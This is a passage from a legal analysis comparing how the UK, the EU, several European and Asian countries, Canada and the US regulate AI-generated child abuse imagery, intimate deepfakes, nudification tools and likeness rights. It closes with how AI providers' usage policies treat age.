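All these figures probably understate how much AI-generated material the analysts see. The IWF warns that its analysts are increasingly likely to mistake synthetic images for photographs. According to its chief executive, Kerry Smith, they can often recognize an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. An analyst who makes this mistake also applies the wrong legal test, because the test for a photograph is the actual age of the person shown, while the test for a pseudo-photograph is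 only the impression of age.

For most of this material, the mistake would not change the outcome. The IWF put the largest share of AI images, 44%, in the 7-to-10 age group, where both tests have the same result. The results differ for people who look close to 18. The IWF's figures can't show how common those cases are, because an analyst who can't tell whether someone is 17 or 19 has little basis for recording the image as CSAM.

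### The British offense covering image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends these tests from images to the tools that make them. Section 72 makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator," with a maximum sentence of five years. A CSA image-generator is a thing made or adapted "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs or prohibited images of children. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of model weights would presumably qualify.

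The prosecution has to show what the tool was for, but not that anyone used it. Because the section uses the definitions of CSAM in the 1978 and 2009 Acts, it covers a model tuned to produce CSAM of wholly invented children. The Scottish version leaves out prohibited images, so it would not cover a model tuned only to produce cartoons.

Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. A person charged with possession also has a defense if he proves that someone sent it to him unrequested and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The law provides further defenses for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and Ofcom, and protects internet services that only carry or store what users upload.

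The Act does not mention general-purpose generators, which can sometimes produce CSAM even though nobody built them to. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the offense "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimize models for this purpose. That is a fair reading of "made or adapted for use," but the section contains no exemption for developers. A court would have to decide whether the offense applies to a company that learns customers want a model for CSAM and adapts it for them. For nudification tools, Parliament instead chose a test based on what a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for.

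In August 2026, the official text of the Act still showed section 72 as not in force. Powell's *MOJ circular* summarizes a November government notice that lists several newly commenced sections, but not section 72.

### Adults who play children

Because the 1978 Act tests actual age in photographs, it never covered pornography in which an adult plays a child. Section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now does, and it has applied in England and Wales since November 6, 2026. To convict someone of possessing or publishing such an image, the prosecution must show that it is pornographic and that a reasonable person would think three things about it:

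- that it portrays two people engaged in sexual activity, in an explicit and realistic way;
- that both people are real;
- that at least one of them "is, or is pretending to be, under 16."

The words "is, or" make this an appearance-based rule as well as the ban on role play that ministers and newspapers describe. If an adult looks 15, a reasonable person may think that she is 15, even if she is not role-playing. The 23-year-old looks 16, so her appearance alone falls just short of the offense, but a title that gives her age as 15 would bring her within it.

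The reasonable person considers sound and any information associated with the image, but only if the defendant possesses that information or published it with the image. Two people could therefore hold copies of the same film, and only the one who had kept the title would be committing an offense. This is fair to someone who never saw the title, but it also gives collectors a reason to rename their files.

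#### Exclusions and defenses

An actor does not count as pretending to be under 16 if it is "fanciful" that the actor really is under 16 in the way pretended. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on how late amendments to the bill affect human rights, gives the example of an adult dressed as a baby. It adds that the offense is not meant to cover a person who is clearly an adult and whose only childlike feature is a school uniform. The offense requires two people, so it does not cover images of one person alone. Parliament also excluded films that the British Board of Film Classification has certified, unless someone has extracted the scene for sexual arousal.

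Proof of adulthood is a defense only for the people in the film. A participant charged with possession must prove that she took part, that nobody suffered non-consensual harm, and that neither person was under 16. If she is charged with publication, she must also prove that she shared the film only with the other participant. The woman can therefore keep a film of herself and send it to her partner, but she cannot sell it. The defense is not available to a director who filmed the scene without taking part, or to a customer, even one who has a copy of her passport.

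A customer could instead rely on proof of age supplied with the film. This would be information associated with the image, and it might persuade a reasonable person that the woman is not under 16. That could help if she merely looks young, but not if she was pretending to be a child, since pretending is enough for the prohibition to apply.

#### What the offense adds for generated images

The people in the image need only appear real. The criminal defense solicitors JD Spicer Zeb note in their *Guide to UK Pornography Laws 2026* that the government has confirmed that a related offense with the same requirement covers realistic AI images. The firm expects this offense to cover them too.

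Even so, section 107 adds little to the law on generated images. A photorealistic indecent image whose subject looks under 18 was already a pseudo-photograph of a child, which carries higher penalties than the new offense. The new offense matters when an invented person looks about 18 or 19 but a caption presents her as 15. The 1978 Act would not cover the image because of her apparent age, but the 2026 Act covers it because of her stated age, provided it is not fanciful that she could be 15. The participants' defense is unavailable for such an image because it shows no real people.

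#### The government's human rights case

The Home Office accepts that the offense interferes with private life, freedom of expression and the enjoyment of property. It justifies this as a way to protect morals, prevent crime and protect the rights of others. The European Court of Human Rights gives states wide latitude on moral questions, although in *Chocholáč v. Slovakia* it ruled against a general ban on prisoners possessing pornography. The Home Office argues that its own ban differs because it targets one specific kind of image.

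The memorandum's evidence of harm is thin. It contends that such pornography "could normalise or glorify" sexual activity with children, might make children less likely to report abuse, and can be a gateway to CSAM. It concedes that there is "limited evidence" on whether watching it leads directly to contact offenses. Much the same argument failed in *Free Speech Coalition*, but the British government does not need it to succeed, because the European Convention recognizes the protection of morals as a legitimate aim in its own right.

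Its more distinctive argument is that the offense covers only portrayals of acts that would be illegal in real life. The age limit is therefore 16, the age of consent, rather than the 18 used in the law on indecent photographs. Oddly, this means pornography in which an adult plays a 17-year-old remains lawful, even though an indecent AI image of an invented 17-year-old is illegal.

The Home Office also accepts that requiring defendants to prove their defenses on the balance of probabilities engages the presumption of innocence, but it considers the requirement proportionate. The requirement seems reasonable for participants, who can usually prove their own ages, but harder on someone who has to prove that he never looked at a file.

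The government tabled this clause on April 10, 2026, shortly before the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, and the bill became law that month. Parliament had little time to examine wording as unusual as "fanciful." Much of the public criticism came later, from outside Parliament. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that performers fear the new pornography offenses could criminalize consensual material, and that platforms have removed large amounts of content and tightened their review procedures. Some of that removal may be overcautious, because deleting a video is less risky for a platform than guessing how old a reasonable person would think the performer is.

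### The European Union and the option to exempt adults

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own criminal law. Its definition of child pornography includes material showing a real child, material showing "any person appearing to be a child," and "realistic images" of a child. The second category covers adults who appear to be children, but the directive lets each state decide whether to punish such material if the person was in fact 18 or older at the time of the depiction.

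The exemption cannot apply to a fully synthetic image, because it depends on the age of a real person depicted. A separate exemption lets states choose not to punish someone who produces realistic images solely for private use, as long as the person used no pornographic material showing a real or apparent child to make them and there is no risk that the images will spread. Relying on the second exemption today would require knowing what was in the generator's training data, which few users know.

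These options help explain why the law still varies so much. According to the IWF, there is no uniform EU-wide ban on AI-generated CSAM. In February 2025, Europol supported authorities from 19 countries in an operation against a group that distributed fully AI-generated material. The authorities identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests. Europol said the lack of national legislation had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

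The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in February 2024. The EU institutions were still negotiating it when the IWF described it in early 2026. The proposal would explicitly address AI-generated material and criminalize models designed to produce CSAM, much as section 72 does in Britain. The Council, which represents national governments, wants an exemption for personal use, which the IWF regards as a loophole. The IWF was still urging the EU to act when it announced its figures for the first half of 2026.

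#### France allows proof of adulthood

As early as 1998, France adopted the kind of exemption that the directive permits. Article 227-23 of its Penal Code applies to pornographic images of a person whose physical appearance is that of a minor, unless it is established that the person was 18 on the day of the recording. The clause does not specify who must establish this, but in practice the defendant needs the proof, since the prosecution can rely on appearance until someone produces a date of birth.

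The 23-year-old's original photograph would be lawful in France if she or the defendant could document her age. A seller with good records is therefore in a much stronger position than a customer who downloaded the picture from a stranger and can't identify her, even though the picture is equally lawful in both cases.

French courts apply another part of the article to invented people, which covers any pornographic "image or representation" of a minor. In 2007, the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, held that this includes drawings of imaginary minors. A court then has to judge the character's age from the work itself, since there is no birth certificate that could disprove its judgment.

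### Germany and South Korea require a clear impression

Courts in Germany and South Korea leave less room for proof of age and instead protect adults who look young by applying a stricter test of whether a person appears to be a minor.

In November 2008, Germany created an offense covering pornography that shows people aged 14 to 17, alongside its existing law on children under 14. Complainants told the Federal Constitutional Court that the new offense would also cover films whose performers were adults but looked younger. On December 6, 2008, a chamber of the court declined to take up the complaint because it read the offense narrowly. An observer would have to conclude clearly that the performer is a minor, and doubt about whether the performer is an adult would not be enough. Adult actors would normally meet that test only if they looked almost like children. Under that reading, the offense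 would probably not cover a film with a 23-year-old performer who could pass for 16, even without proof of her age.

The German rules on possession also differ by age group. For children under 14, possessing a realistic depiction is an offense even if the events never took place. For 14-to-17-year-olds, the possession offense requires content that reproduces an actual event. Keeping a photorealistic generated image of an invented person can therefore be a crime if she looks 12. If she looks 16, this offense does not apply, although distributing either image remains punishable.

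South Korea arrived at a similar standard after adopting a much looser one. An amendment in 2011 extended its law on child sexual exploitation to persons or representations that viewers "could" perceive as children or adolescents, and the legislature inserted "clearly" the following year. In 2014, the Supreme Court of Korea held that an average member of society, looking at the material objectively, must recognize the person as a minor beyond doubt. Looking somewhat young is not enough. The court told judges to weigh physical development together with the source of the video, how it was made and any information about the performer's identity. Proof of adulthood is therefore part of the evidence of how old the performer appears, rather than a separate defense.

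The Constitutional Court of Korea upheld the extension to persons and drawn characters in 2015 by five votes to four. The dissenters thought that "representations" was too vague a term for a criminal law with heavy penalties. In 2019, the Supreme Court applied the clear-recognition test to animation, where judges consider the character's name, clothing, voice and place in the story as well as apparent age.

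For synthetic images, the German and Korean approach has an advantage over the French one. The French right to prove adulthood is useless if the person depicted does not exist, whereas requiring a clear impression that the person is a minor protects the maker of an image whether or not the person is real. However, this requirement leaves out most invented 16- and 17-year-olds, because few people that age look unmistakably under 18. Real teenagers are less affected, since Germany and Korea also prohibit images of actual minors regardless of how old they look.

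### Canada's exceptions for private material

Canada's Criminal Code covers visual representations of a person "who is or is depicted as being" under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the person may be imaginary and that the test is objective, so it depends on whether a reasonable observer would perceive the person as under 18, regardless of what the author or owner had in mind. The provision can therefore cover drawings as well as photographs.

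Proof of adulthood does not help if the image depicts the adult as a minor. If a defendant charged with making or publishing such material says he believed the performer was an adult, the Code explicitly requires him to have taken all reasonable steps both to find out her age and to ensure that the image did not depict her as younger than 18. The 23-year-old's birth certificate would satisfy only the first requirement.

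The Canadian court was more willing than the American one to accept uncertain evidence of harm. It held that Parliament needed only a reasoned apprehension that possessing such material harms children, not scientific proof. It upheld the possession offense but, out of concern for private expression, made two exceptions. One protects written or visual works that the accused created alone and keeps strictly for personal use. The other protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity that the accused made or appears in. Three of the nine judges would have upheld the law without either exception.

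The court was thinking of diaries and sketches when it wrote the first exception. It is hard to say whether a person who types a prompt into an image generator has created the result "alone", since the model was trained on other people's photographs. If the Canadian exception applies, it goes further than *Anderegg* by protecting making the image as well as keeping it. It is also narrower, because it would not cover an image that a friend had generated, whereas *Stanley* protects a person who keeps obscene material at home whoever made it.

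### The rules compared

| Country and rule | What is tested | Images covered | Is actual adulthood a defense? | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, photographs | Actual age | Photographs | Yes, because the offense requires a real child | The prosecution must prove that the subject was under 18 |
| England and Wales, pseudo-photographs | Predominant impression of age | Images that appear to be photographs | No | Does not arise |
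| England and Wales, prohibited images | Predominant impression of age, plus obscenity | Non-photographic images, including drawings | No | Does not arise |
| England and Wales, section 107 | Whether a reasonable person would think someone is, or is pretending to be, under 16 | Realistic pornography showing two people who appear real | Only for participants | The defendant |
| EU directive of 2011 | Actual or apparent age | Images of real or apparent children, and realistic images | Each member state may decide, where a real person merely looks like a child | National law decides |
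| France | Physical appearance of a minor | Images of real people; a separate clause covers representations of imaginary minors | Yes, for a real person who was 18 when recorded | Not specified; in practice the defendant needs the proof |
| Germany | Whether an observer would clearly conclude that the person is a minor | Distribution: real and fictional content. Possession: realistic content for under-14s, actual events for ages 14 to 17 | Not if the person clearly looks like a minor | The prosecution must prove the clear impression |
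| South Korea | Whether an average person would clearly recognize a minor | Real people and drawn or generated characters | Not separately, though evidence of identity counts | The prosecution must prove clear recognition |
| Canada | Whether a reasonable observer would perceive someone under 18 | All visual representations, including drawings | No, if the image depicts the adult as a minor | A maker or publisher who pleads mistake must have taken all reasonable steps |

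## Identity and consent in synthetic image law

Laws on intimate deepfakes depend mainly on who is shown and whether that person consented, but most also require the image to look real. A woman who is recognizable in a humiliating deepfake, and who refused permission for it, can therefore have no protection if the image doesn't look real enough.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images online. It has separate offenses for authentic images and for "digital forgeries," and it treats adults and minors differently within each. To convict someone over a forgery of an adult, the prosecution has to prove all of the following:

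| Element | What the prosecution must prove | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The defendant knowingly published an intimate image through an online service | Fact |
| Technology | Someone made or altered the image with AI or other technological means | Fact |
| Identity | The image is of an "identifiable individual," whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic appears in connection with it | Fact, although it depends on recognizable features |
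| Realism | A reasonable person viewing the image as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" | Appearance |
| Consent | She did not consent to publication | Fact |
| Exposure | She did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting | Fact |
| Public concern | What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern | A judgment about subject matter |
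| Harm | The defendant meant the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm | Fact |

Consent means an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization," free from force, fraud and coercion. A woman who agrees to the making of an image has not agreed to its publication, and sending it to one person does not authorize him to post it. For authentic images of adults, the offense depends on whether the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was made or obtained, and there is no separate consent element.

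The exposure element makes more sense for authentic images than for forgeries. Someone who puts a pornographic actress's face into a new scene might argue that she had already exposed her body commercially. The better answer is that she exposed nothing shown in the scene because it never happened, but the wording permits both readings.

#### What changes for minors

The offense for forgeries of minors omits the elements of consent, exposure, public concern and harm. The prosecution must instead prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years, compared with two for forgeries of adults.

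The realism test still applies, because it is part of the definition of a digital forgery. The age test is fact-based, because a minor is anyone under 18. A forgery of the 23-year-old therefore falls under the adult offense, even though she looks 16.

The Act excludes images that already count as child pornography or as obscene images of minors under § 1466A. The offense covering images of minors therefore matters mostly for nude images that are not explicit enough to fall under those laws.

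#### A crude, a labeled and a convincing fake

Suppose the 23-year-old's former boyfriend posts three fake nudes of her, without her consent and in order to humiliate her.

Suppose a man makes two images of a woman. In the first, he pastes her face onto another woman's body and leaves the edges visible. Her friends and colleagues recognize her at once, but nobody would mistake the image for a real photograph, so it fails the Act's realism test and posting it is not an offense. The second is a convincing AI image, and it meets every element of the offense.

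The third case is the same convincing image with a caption saying that AI generated it. The Act does not mention labels, so the result depends on what viewing a depiction "as a whole" includes. If it includes only the picture, the caption changes nothing, but if it includes the whole post, a reasonable viewer would know that the image is fake. The first reading fits the text better, because the definition compares one visual depiction with another and a caption is not part of either. It also prevents a forger from escaping liability by adding a caption. The word "FAKE" printed across the image would be a harder case, because it would be part of the picture.

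The crude fake may still be illegal under state law because, as WashU Law notes, the Act does not preempt state laws on intimate images. It is less clear whether the woman could sue in federal court. Congress created a civil claim for victims of intimate-image abuse in 2022, but the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) considers it unsettled whether that claim covers forgeries. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* explains that the 2025 Act could support either reading. The Act has separate offenses for forgeries and intimate images, which suggests that they are different, but it defines a forgery as a kind of intimate image.

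### Morphed images of identifiable minors

The federal ban on morphed images of minors is much older and has a looser test of realism, since the image does not have to be indistinguishable from a photograph. The minor's consent is irrelevant.

Congress adopted the morphing provision in 1996 together with the "appears to be" ban that the Supreme Court struck down in *Free Speech Coalition*. The challengers did not contest the morphing provision, so the Court did not rule on it. But the Court remarked, in a passage quoted in the *Anderegg* opinion on Law.co, that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the material in *Ferber*.

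Lower courts then had to decide whether the First Amendment protects morphed images. The Second Circuit held in 2011 that it does not, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in 2012 in *Doe v. Boland*. Boland, a lawyer who testified as an expert for defendants, had altered stock photographs of two girls to show courts how hard it was to tell real images from fakes. The Sixth Circuit upheld a $300,000 award to the girls, even though he had used the images as examples of fakes.

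#### The disagreement between appeals courts

In 2014, the Eighth Circuit reached a similar result through different reasoning. According to Justia's *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the defendant had superimposed his 11-year-old half-sister's face on a woman's in a sexual image and sent it to the girl's Facebook page. The court treated the image as protected speech because no child had been abused in making it. But it upheld his conviction for distribution because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the girl and no less restrictive way to do so.

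The Eighth Circuit relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court refused to exclude videos of animal cruelty from First Amendment protection. The Court described *Ferber* as a special case because the market for child pornography was "intrinsically related" to the underlying abuse. On the Eighth Circuit's reading, a morphed image loses protection only if it depicts the abuse of a real minor, who need not be the minor whose face appears.

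The most detailed reply is the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020). Mecham had placed his granddaughters' faces on adult bodies in pornography, and he argued that the material was protected because it recorded no abuse. The court answered that *Stevens* mentioned child pornography only in passing and never discussed harm to a child's reputation and emotional well-being, which the Supreme Court had long treated as a reason for banning such material. It added that Mecham's argument would also undermine established bans on some images of real children that do not depict an act of abuse, such as secretly filmed nude images.

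The Fifth Circuit's position is more convincing. If abuse during production were the only harm that counted, child pornography law would not recognize the harm to a child whose classmates circulate a convincing fake of her. The Eighth Circuit's reasoning can still protect her when someone distributes the image, but it is weaker for possession, where the image may never reach her or anyone she knows.

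Mecham was convicted of possession. He did not argue that *Stanley* protected him at home, and the Fifth Circuit expressly left that question open. *Anderegg* does not answer it either, because the images in that case could not be linked to any actual child.

#### The same images at sentencing

In *Mecham*, the Fifth Circuit used identity to decide guilt and appearance to decide part of the sentence. The trial judge had increased the sentencing range under a guideline for sadistic material. The Fifth Circuit held that the increase depends on whether a reasonable viewer would conclude that the image shows someone being hurt. Because the bodies were obviously those of adults, intercourse alone did not meet this test, and the range fell from 97–121 months to 63–78 months.

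An image therefore need not be convincing in every respect to fall under the morphing provision. Jason (2025), in a student note for the Alabama Law Review, defends this breadth on grounds of human dignity. On that view, states may prohibit pornographic images of an identifiable minor regardless of the images' quality or whether the child ever learns of them.

### Creating a fake in England and Wales

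English law first addressed the sharing of deepfakes. The Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media* describes an offense of sharing a photograph or film that "shows or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Making or keeping such an image was still legal.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* closed that gap on February 6, 2026, when it became an offense to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person without her consent and without reasonably believing that she consents. The prosecution does not have to prove publication, harm or a wish to distress her, so the former boyfriend could be guilty even if he never posted his fakes.

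A purported intimate image has to pass three tests of appearance:

- It "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person," although it is not, or not only, one.
- It appears to show her in an intimate state.
- It "appears to be of an adult."

The words "or to include" may cover some crude fakes, since a pasted face is visibly a photograph of the woman. A court would still have to decide whether an obvious collage appears to show *her* in an intimate state. Like the US Act, the provision contains nothing about labels, and a caption would not change what the image appears to show.

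The third test has odd results for people who do not look their age. A fake nude of the 23-year-old who looks 16 appears to show a child, so it is not a purported intimate image. If it is indecent, the law on pseudo-photographs applies instead, with much heavier penalties and no element of consent. A fake nude of a 17-year-old who looks 20 appears to show an adult, so the creation offense applies, and the maker can argue that she consented.

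Requesting such an image is also an offense, even if nobody makes it and wherever the person asked is. Accepting an offer can count as a request. Defendants to either charge can avoid conviction by proving that they had a reasonable excuse, which Parliament did not define. Within two years, the government must review how that defense is working.

### The British offense covering nudification tools

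Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers people who make, adapt, supply or offer a tool "for use as a generator of purported intimate images." It has been in force since June 29, 2026, and carries a maximum sentence of three years. It applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. An app advertised as a way to undress people in photographs would plainly qualify, but a general image generator probably would not unless its maker also promoted it for this purpose.

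Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explain that the ban covers these generators whether people use them for consensual or non-consensual images. Consent matters only to a defense, for which the supplier must prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without the subject's consent.

When a company releases an app, no images exist yet, so there is no consent to examine. Parliament could prohibit the tool because of its evident purpose and require the supplier to deal with consent. This is a sensible way to apply a fact-based principle to a tool, but it burdens legitimate suppliers, such as a company that makes AI images for adult performers who want them. They fall within the offense from the start and have to prove their precautions.

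Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says the Act targets people who use these tools as well as those who create them. Section 99 itself does not cover users. They face the separate offenses of creating or requesting an image, which do depend on consent.

### The European ban on nudification

The EU's ban applies to AI systems rather than to individual images. It took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the main clause, which prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that generates or manipulates "realistic" intimate material of an "identifiable natural person" without that person's consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and given for that particular generation or manipulation.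 The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists three situations from the political agreement behind the clause: marketing a system in order to create such content, marketing one without reasonable safety measures against it, and using one for that purpose. These are narrower than the clause read alone, which might seem to ban any image generator that a determined user could misuse. The European Parliament's *AI Act* similarly says that providers may not market these systems without "adequate technical safeguards." Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

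How much protection is adequate remains uncertain. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. Providers therefore have to comply before they know how the Commission will interpret the rule.

A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It uses the definitions in the 2011 directive, which can cover an invented child because of how the image looks. The first clause uses a different test and does not cover an invented adult, because she has no identity.

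The ban applies to "deployers," which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. National law therefore determines whether the former boyfriend committed an offense by making his fakes at home. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalize publishing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent when doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

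| Law | Words on realism | Words on identity | Role of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, adults | "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" | "identifiable individual" | The prosecution must prove there was no consent to publication |
| U.S. Code, morphed images | "to appear that" | "identifiable minor" | None |
| England and Wales, creating an image | "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film" | "another person" | The prosecution must prove there was no consent to creation and no reasonable belief in it |
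| England and Wales, supplying a tool | The same | "a person" | The supplier can prove reasonable steps against non-consensual use |
| EU ban | "realistic" | "identifiable natural person" | Must be explicit and specific to the generation |

### How a provider could know about consent

The company running an image generator can see the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the output, but none of these shows whether the person in the picture consented.

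Under all these laws, the consent that matters is that of the person shown. A user's ticking a box to say that he has permission does not prove that this person consented. Checking that the user is the person in the photograph gives better evidence, because someone who asks for an image of herself has normally agreed to its creation. However, this check cannot rule out that someone else is pressuring her, and it does not help a photographer working with a model.

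A signed release can protect the photographer, depending on its scope. English law accepts general consent that covers the particular act, so a photographer's model could authorize a series of images in advance. The EU clause requires specific consent to the generation, so a blanket release is risky. In the United States, a release that covers only creation would not authorize publication. A company operating in all three places would need to follow the strictest version of each requirement.

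A provider can instead refuse every realistic intimate image of a real person. It then doesn't need to know whether the person consented, although it still has to work out whether the person is real. This rule prohibits more than the law does, since it also blocks adults who want images of themselves, but most general-purpose providers will probably prefer it.

Governments have not settled how to verify consent in ordinary pornography either. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires ministers to review how internet services verify the age and consent of people who appear in pornography, and to report within a year of the Act's passage. It also lets ministers impose duties to check both, including duties that apply when someone withdraws consent. Someone who tests a generator's safeguards by trying to produce a fake nude may be committing the offense of creating or requesting one. The Act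 allows ministers to create a defense for authorized testers.

### Lookalikes and soundalikes

A picture can exploit someone's identity without copying any image of her. Courts first faced this problem in advertising, decades before image generators.

In 1983, Christian Dior ran an advertisement showing the guests at a fictional wedding. Its advertising agency wanted Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis among them but knew she was unlikely to agree, so it hired a secretary who looked like her. New York law prohibited using a person's "portrait or picture" in advertising without written consent. The secretary had consented to the use of her photograph, but in *Onassis v. Christian Dior*, decided in January 1984, the court barred the advertisement because the picture was meant to make viewers think of Onassis and could therefore count as her portrait. The secretary could still use her resemblance to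 Onassis in other settings, such as parties and plays.

*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) applied similar reasoning to a voice. Bette Midler had declined to sing in a car commercial, so the advertising agency hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had permission to use the song. California's statute did not cover the imitation, because it protected Midler's actual voice and the agency had recorded someone else's. But the Ninth Circuit allowed her to sue under the common law, holding that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

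In both cases, appearance rather than fact determined whose rights were at stake, which reverses the usual approach. Consent therefore had to come from the person imitated, not the person in front of the camera or microphone. The same approach suits an AI image that resembles a woman even though nobody used her photograph. It has limits, however, because both cases involved famous people, commercial advertising and deliberate imitation.

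#### Recent likeness laws

Legislatures have begun to write this approach into statutes. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in effect since July 2024, protects both a person's actual voice and simulations of it. A person can therefore sue over a soundalike recording under the statute, without relying on a common-law claim like Midler's. The law also allows lawsuits against distributors of tools whose primary purpose is to produce people's likenesses or voices without authorization.

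In July 2025, Denmark's government published a draft amendment to its copyright act for consultation. It would let people object when others share realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent, even if the imitations are neither sexual nor commercial. Protection would continue for 50 years after death, with an exception for satire and parody. The terms of any final law may differ.

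### When a chance resemblance should count

A generator can also produce a face that resembles a real person by accident. If resemblance alone were enough for a legal claim, almost any photorealistic image of an invented adult would be at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in a million looks so much like a given generated face that people who know them would mistake it for theirs. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so at least 250 could object to each image.

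The criminal laws mostly avoid this result through their mental elements. The English offense covers only someone who intentionally creates an image of another person, and the American one covers only someone who knowingly publishes a forgery of an identifiable individual. A person who has never heard of the woman would have a strong defense under either.

Resemblance should count when something connects the image to the person it resembles. The connection is clearest when the user named that person, uploaded their photograph or adapted a model to reproduce their face. A publisher can also create a connection afterwards by attaching a real person's name to a picture of an invented one, since viewers will then take it to be the real person. In both Onassis and Midler, the connection was that the advertisers had set out to imitate the plaintiff.

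Responsibility is harder to assign when a generator reproduces a woman's face from photographs in its training data. The match is no coincidence, but the user may not know she exists. Convicting him would then be unfair, but the developer chose the training data and is better able to test for such matches.

An image that resembles a real woman by coincidence can still hurt her if her colleagues believe it shows her. The fair response is to treat removal separately from punishment. Once she has shown that people recognize her in the image, a publisher who has been told should take it down, since the publisher loses little by replacing one invented face with another. Someone who knowingly continues to circulate it as a picture of her can no longer use coincidence as a defense.

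### Satire, art and labeled fakes

The main free-speech objection is that these laws may punish images that deceive nobody. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a fake magazine interview, labeled as a parody, in which the televangelist Jerry Falwell described a sexual encounter with his mother. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously denied him damages for emotional distress because public figures must show that the publisher made a false statement of fact, either knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was true. If crude sexual satire in words is protected, a labeled image of a politician seems to have a claim to protection too.

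The realism tests partly address this objection, because a painting, a caricature or an obvious collage of a naked president is not "indistinguishable" from a photograph or "realistic." Artists therefore have many ways to make the same point. The American exception for matters of public concern gives further room for political images, and the English defense of reasonable excuse might too. The EU clause, as Jarovsky quotes it, has no such exception.

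How to treat labeled photorealistic fakes remains in dispute. Whether a label helps depends on the wrong the law is meant to prevent. If that wrong is deception, a clear label can prevent it. In 1985, a federal court ruled against an advertiser that used a Woody Allen lookalike, but allowed the lookalike to keep working where a bold disclaimer or the context made clear that Allen was not involved.

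An intimate deepfake wrongs the real woman it depicts even when viewers know it is false. They still see a sexual picture of her that she did not agree to, and the forger has still used her face to make it. A label marking the picture as fake is also easy to lose when someone crops or reposts it.

A New York law signed in 2020 treats disclaimers differently depending on the use. Someone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film can avoid liability with a conspicuous disclaimer, because that part of the law is meant to keep the public from being misled about whether the use was authorized. A disclaimer is no defense under the part that covers sexually explicit fakes of living people.

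This reply is strongest for private individuals, because a fake nude of them contributes nothing to public debate. It is weaker for politicians, because degrading the powerful is part of satire. It also exposes a weakness in the realism tests. If the harm remains when viewers know that an image is fake, it can also remain when the image is visibly crude, so dignity alone cannot explain why the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* excludes badly pasted faces. The better justification is that the exclusion keeps criminal law away from drawings, collage and caricature, although it leaves some humiliated people without a federal remedy.

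## How model providers' rules treat age

Model providers usually write only a sentence or two about minors, while legislatures write long definitions because juries have to apply them. The providers' short rules are enough to warn customers and to justify refusing a request or closing an account. Few providers explain how they judge a character's age, or what happens when the character's looks contradict the story. Providers settle these questions mainly through how they build their filters.

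### The written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit the "sexualisation of anyone under 18" and CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated." The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also bans sexual content involving minors "whether fictional or real" (OpenAI, 2025). For fictional minors, this ban has to depend on stated or apparent age, although "anyone under 18" on its own reads like a test of actual age.

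Under the usage policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, users may not sexualize minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model," according to the April text in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). Anthropic treats anyone under 18 as a minor "regardless of jurisdiction," so a sexual scene about a 17-year-old character breaks its policy even in England, where pornography in which an adult plays a 17-year-old is lawful. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* notes that Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video, so the rule applies mainly to text.

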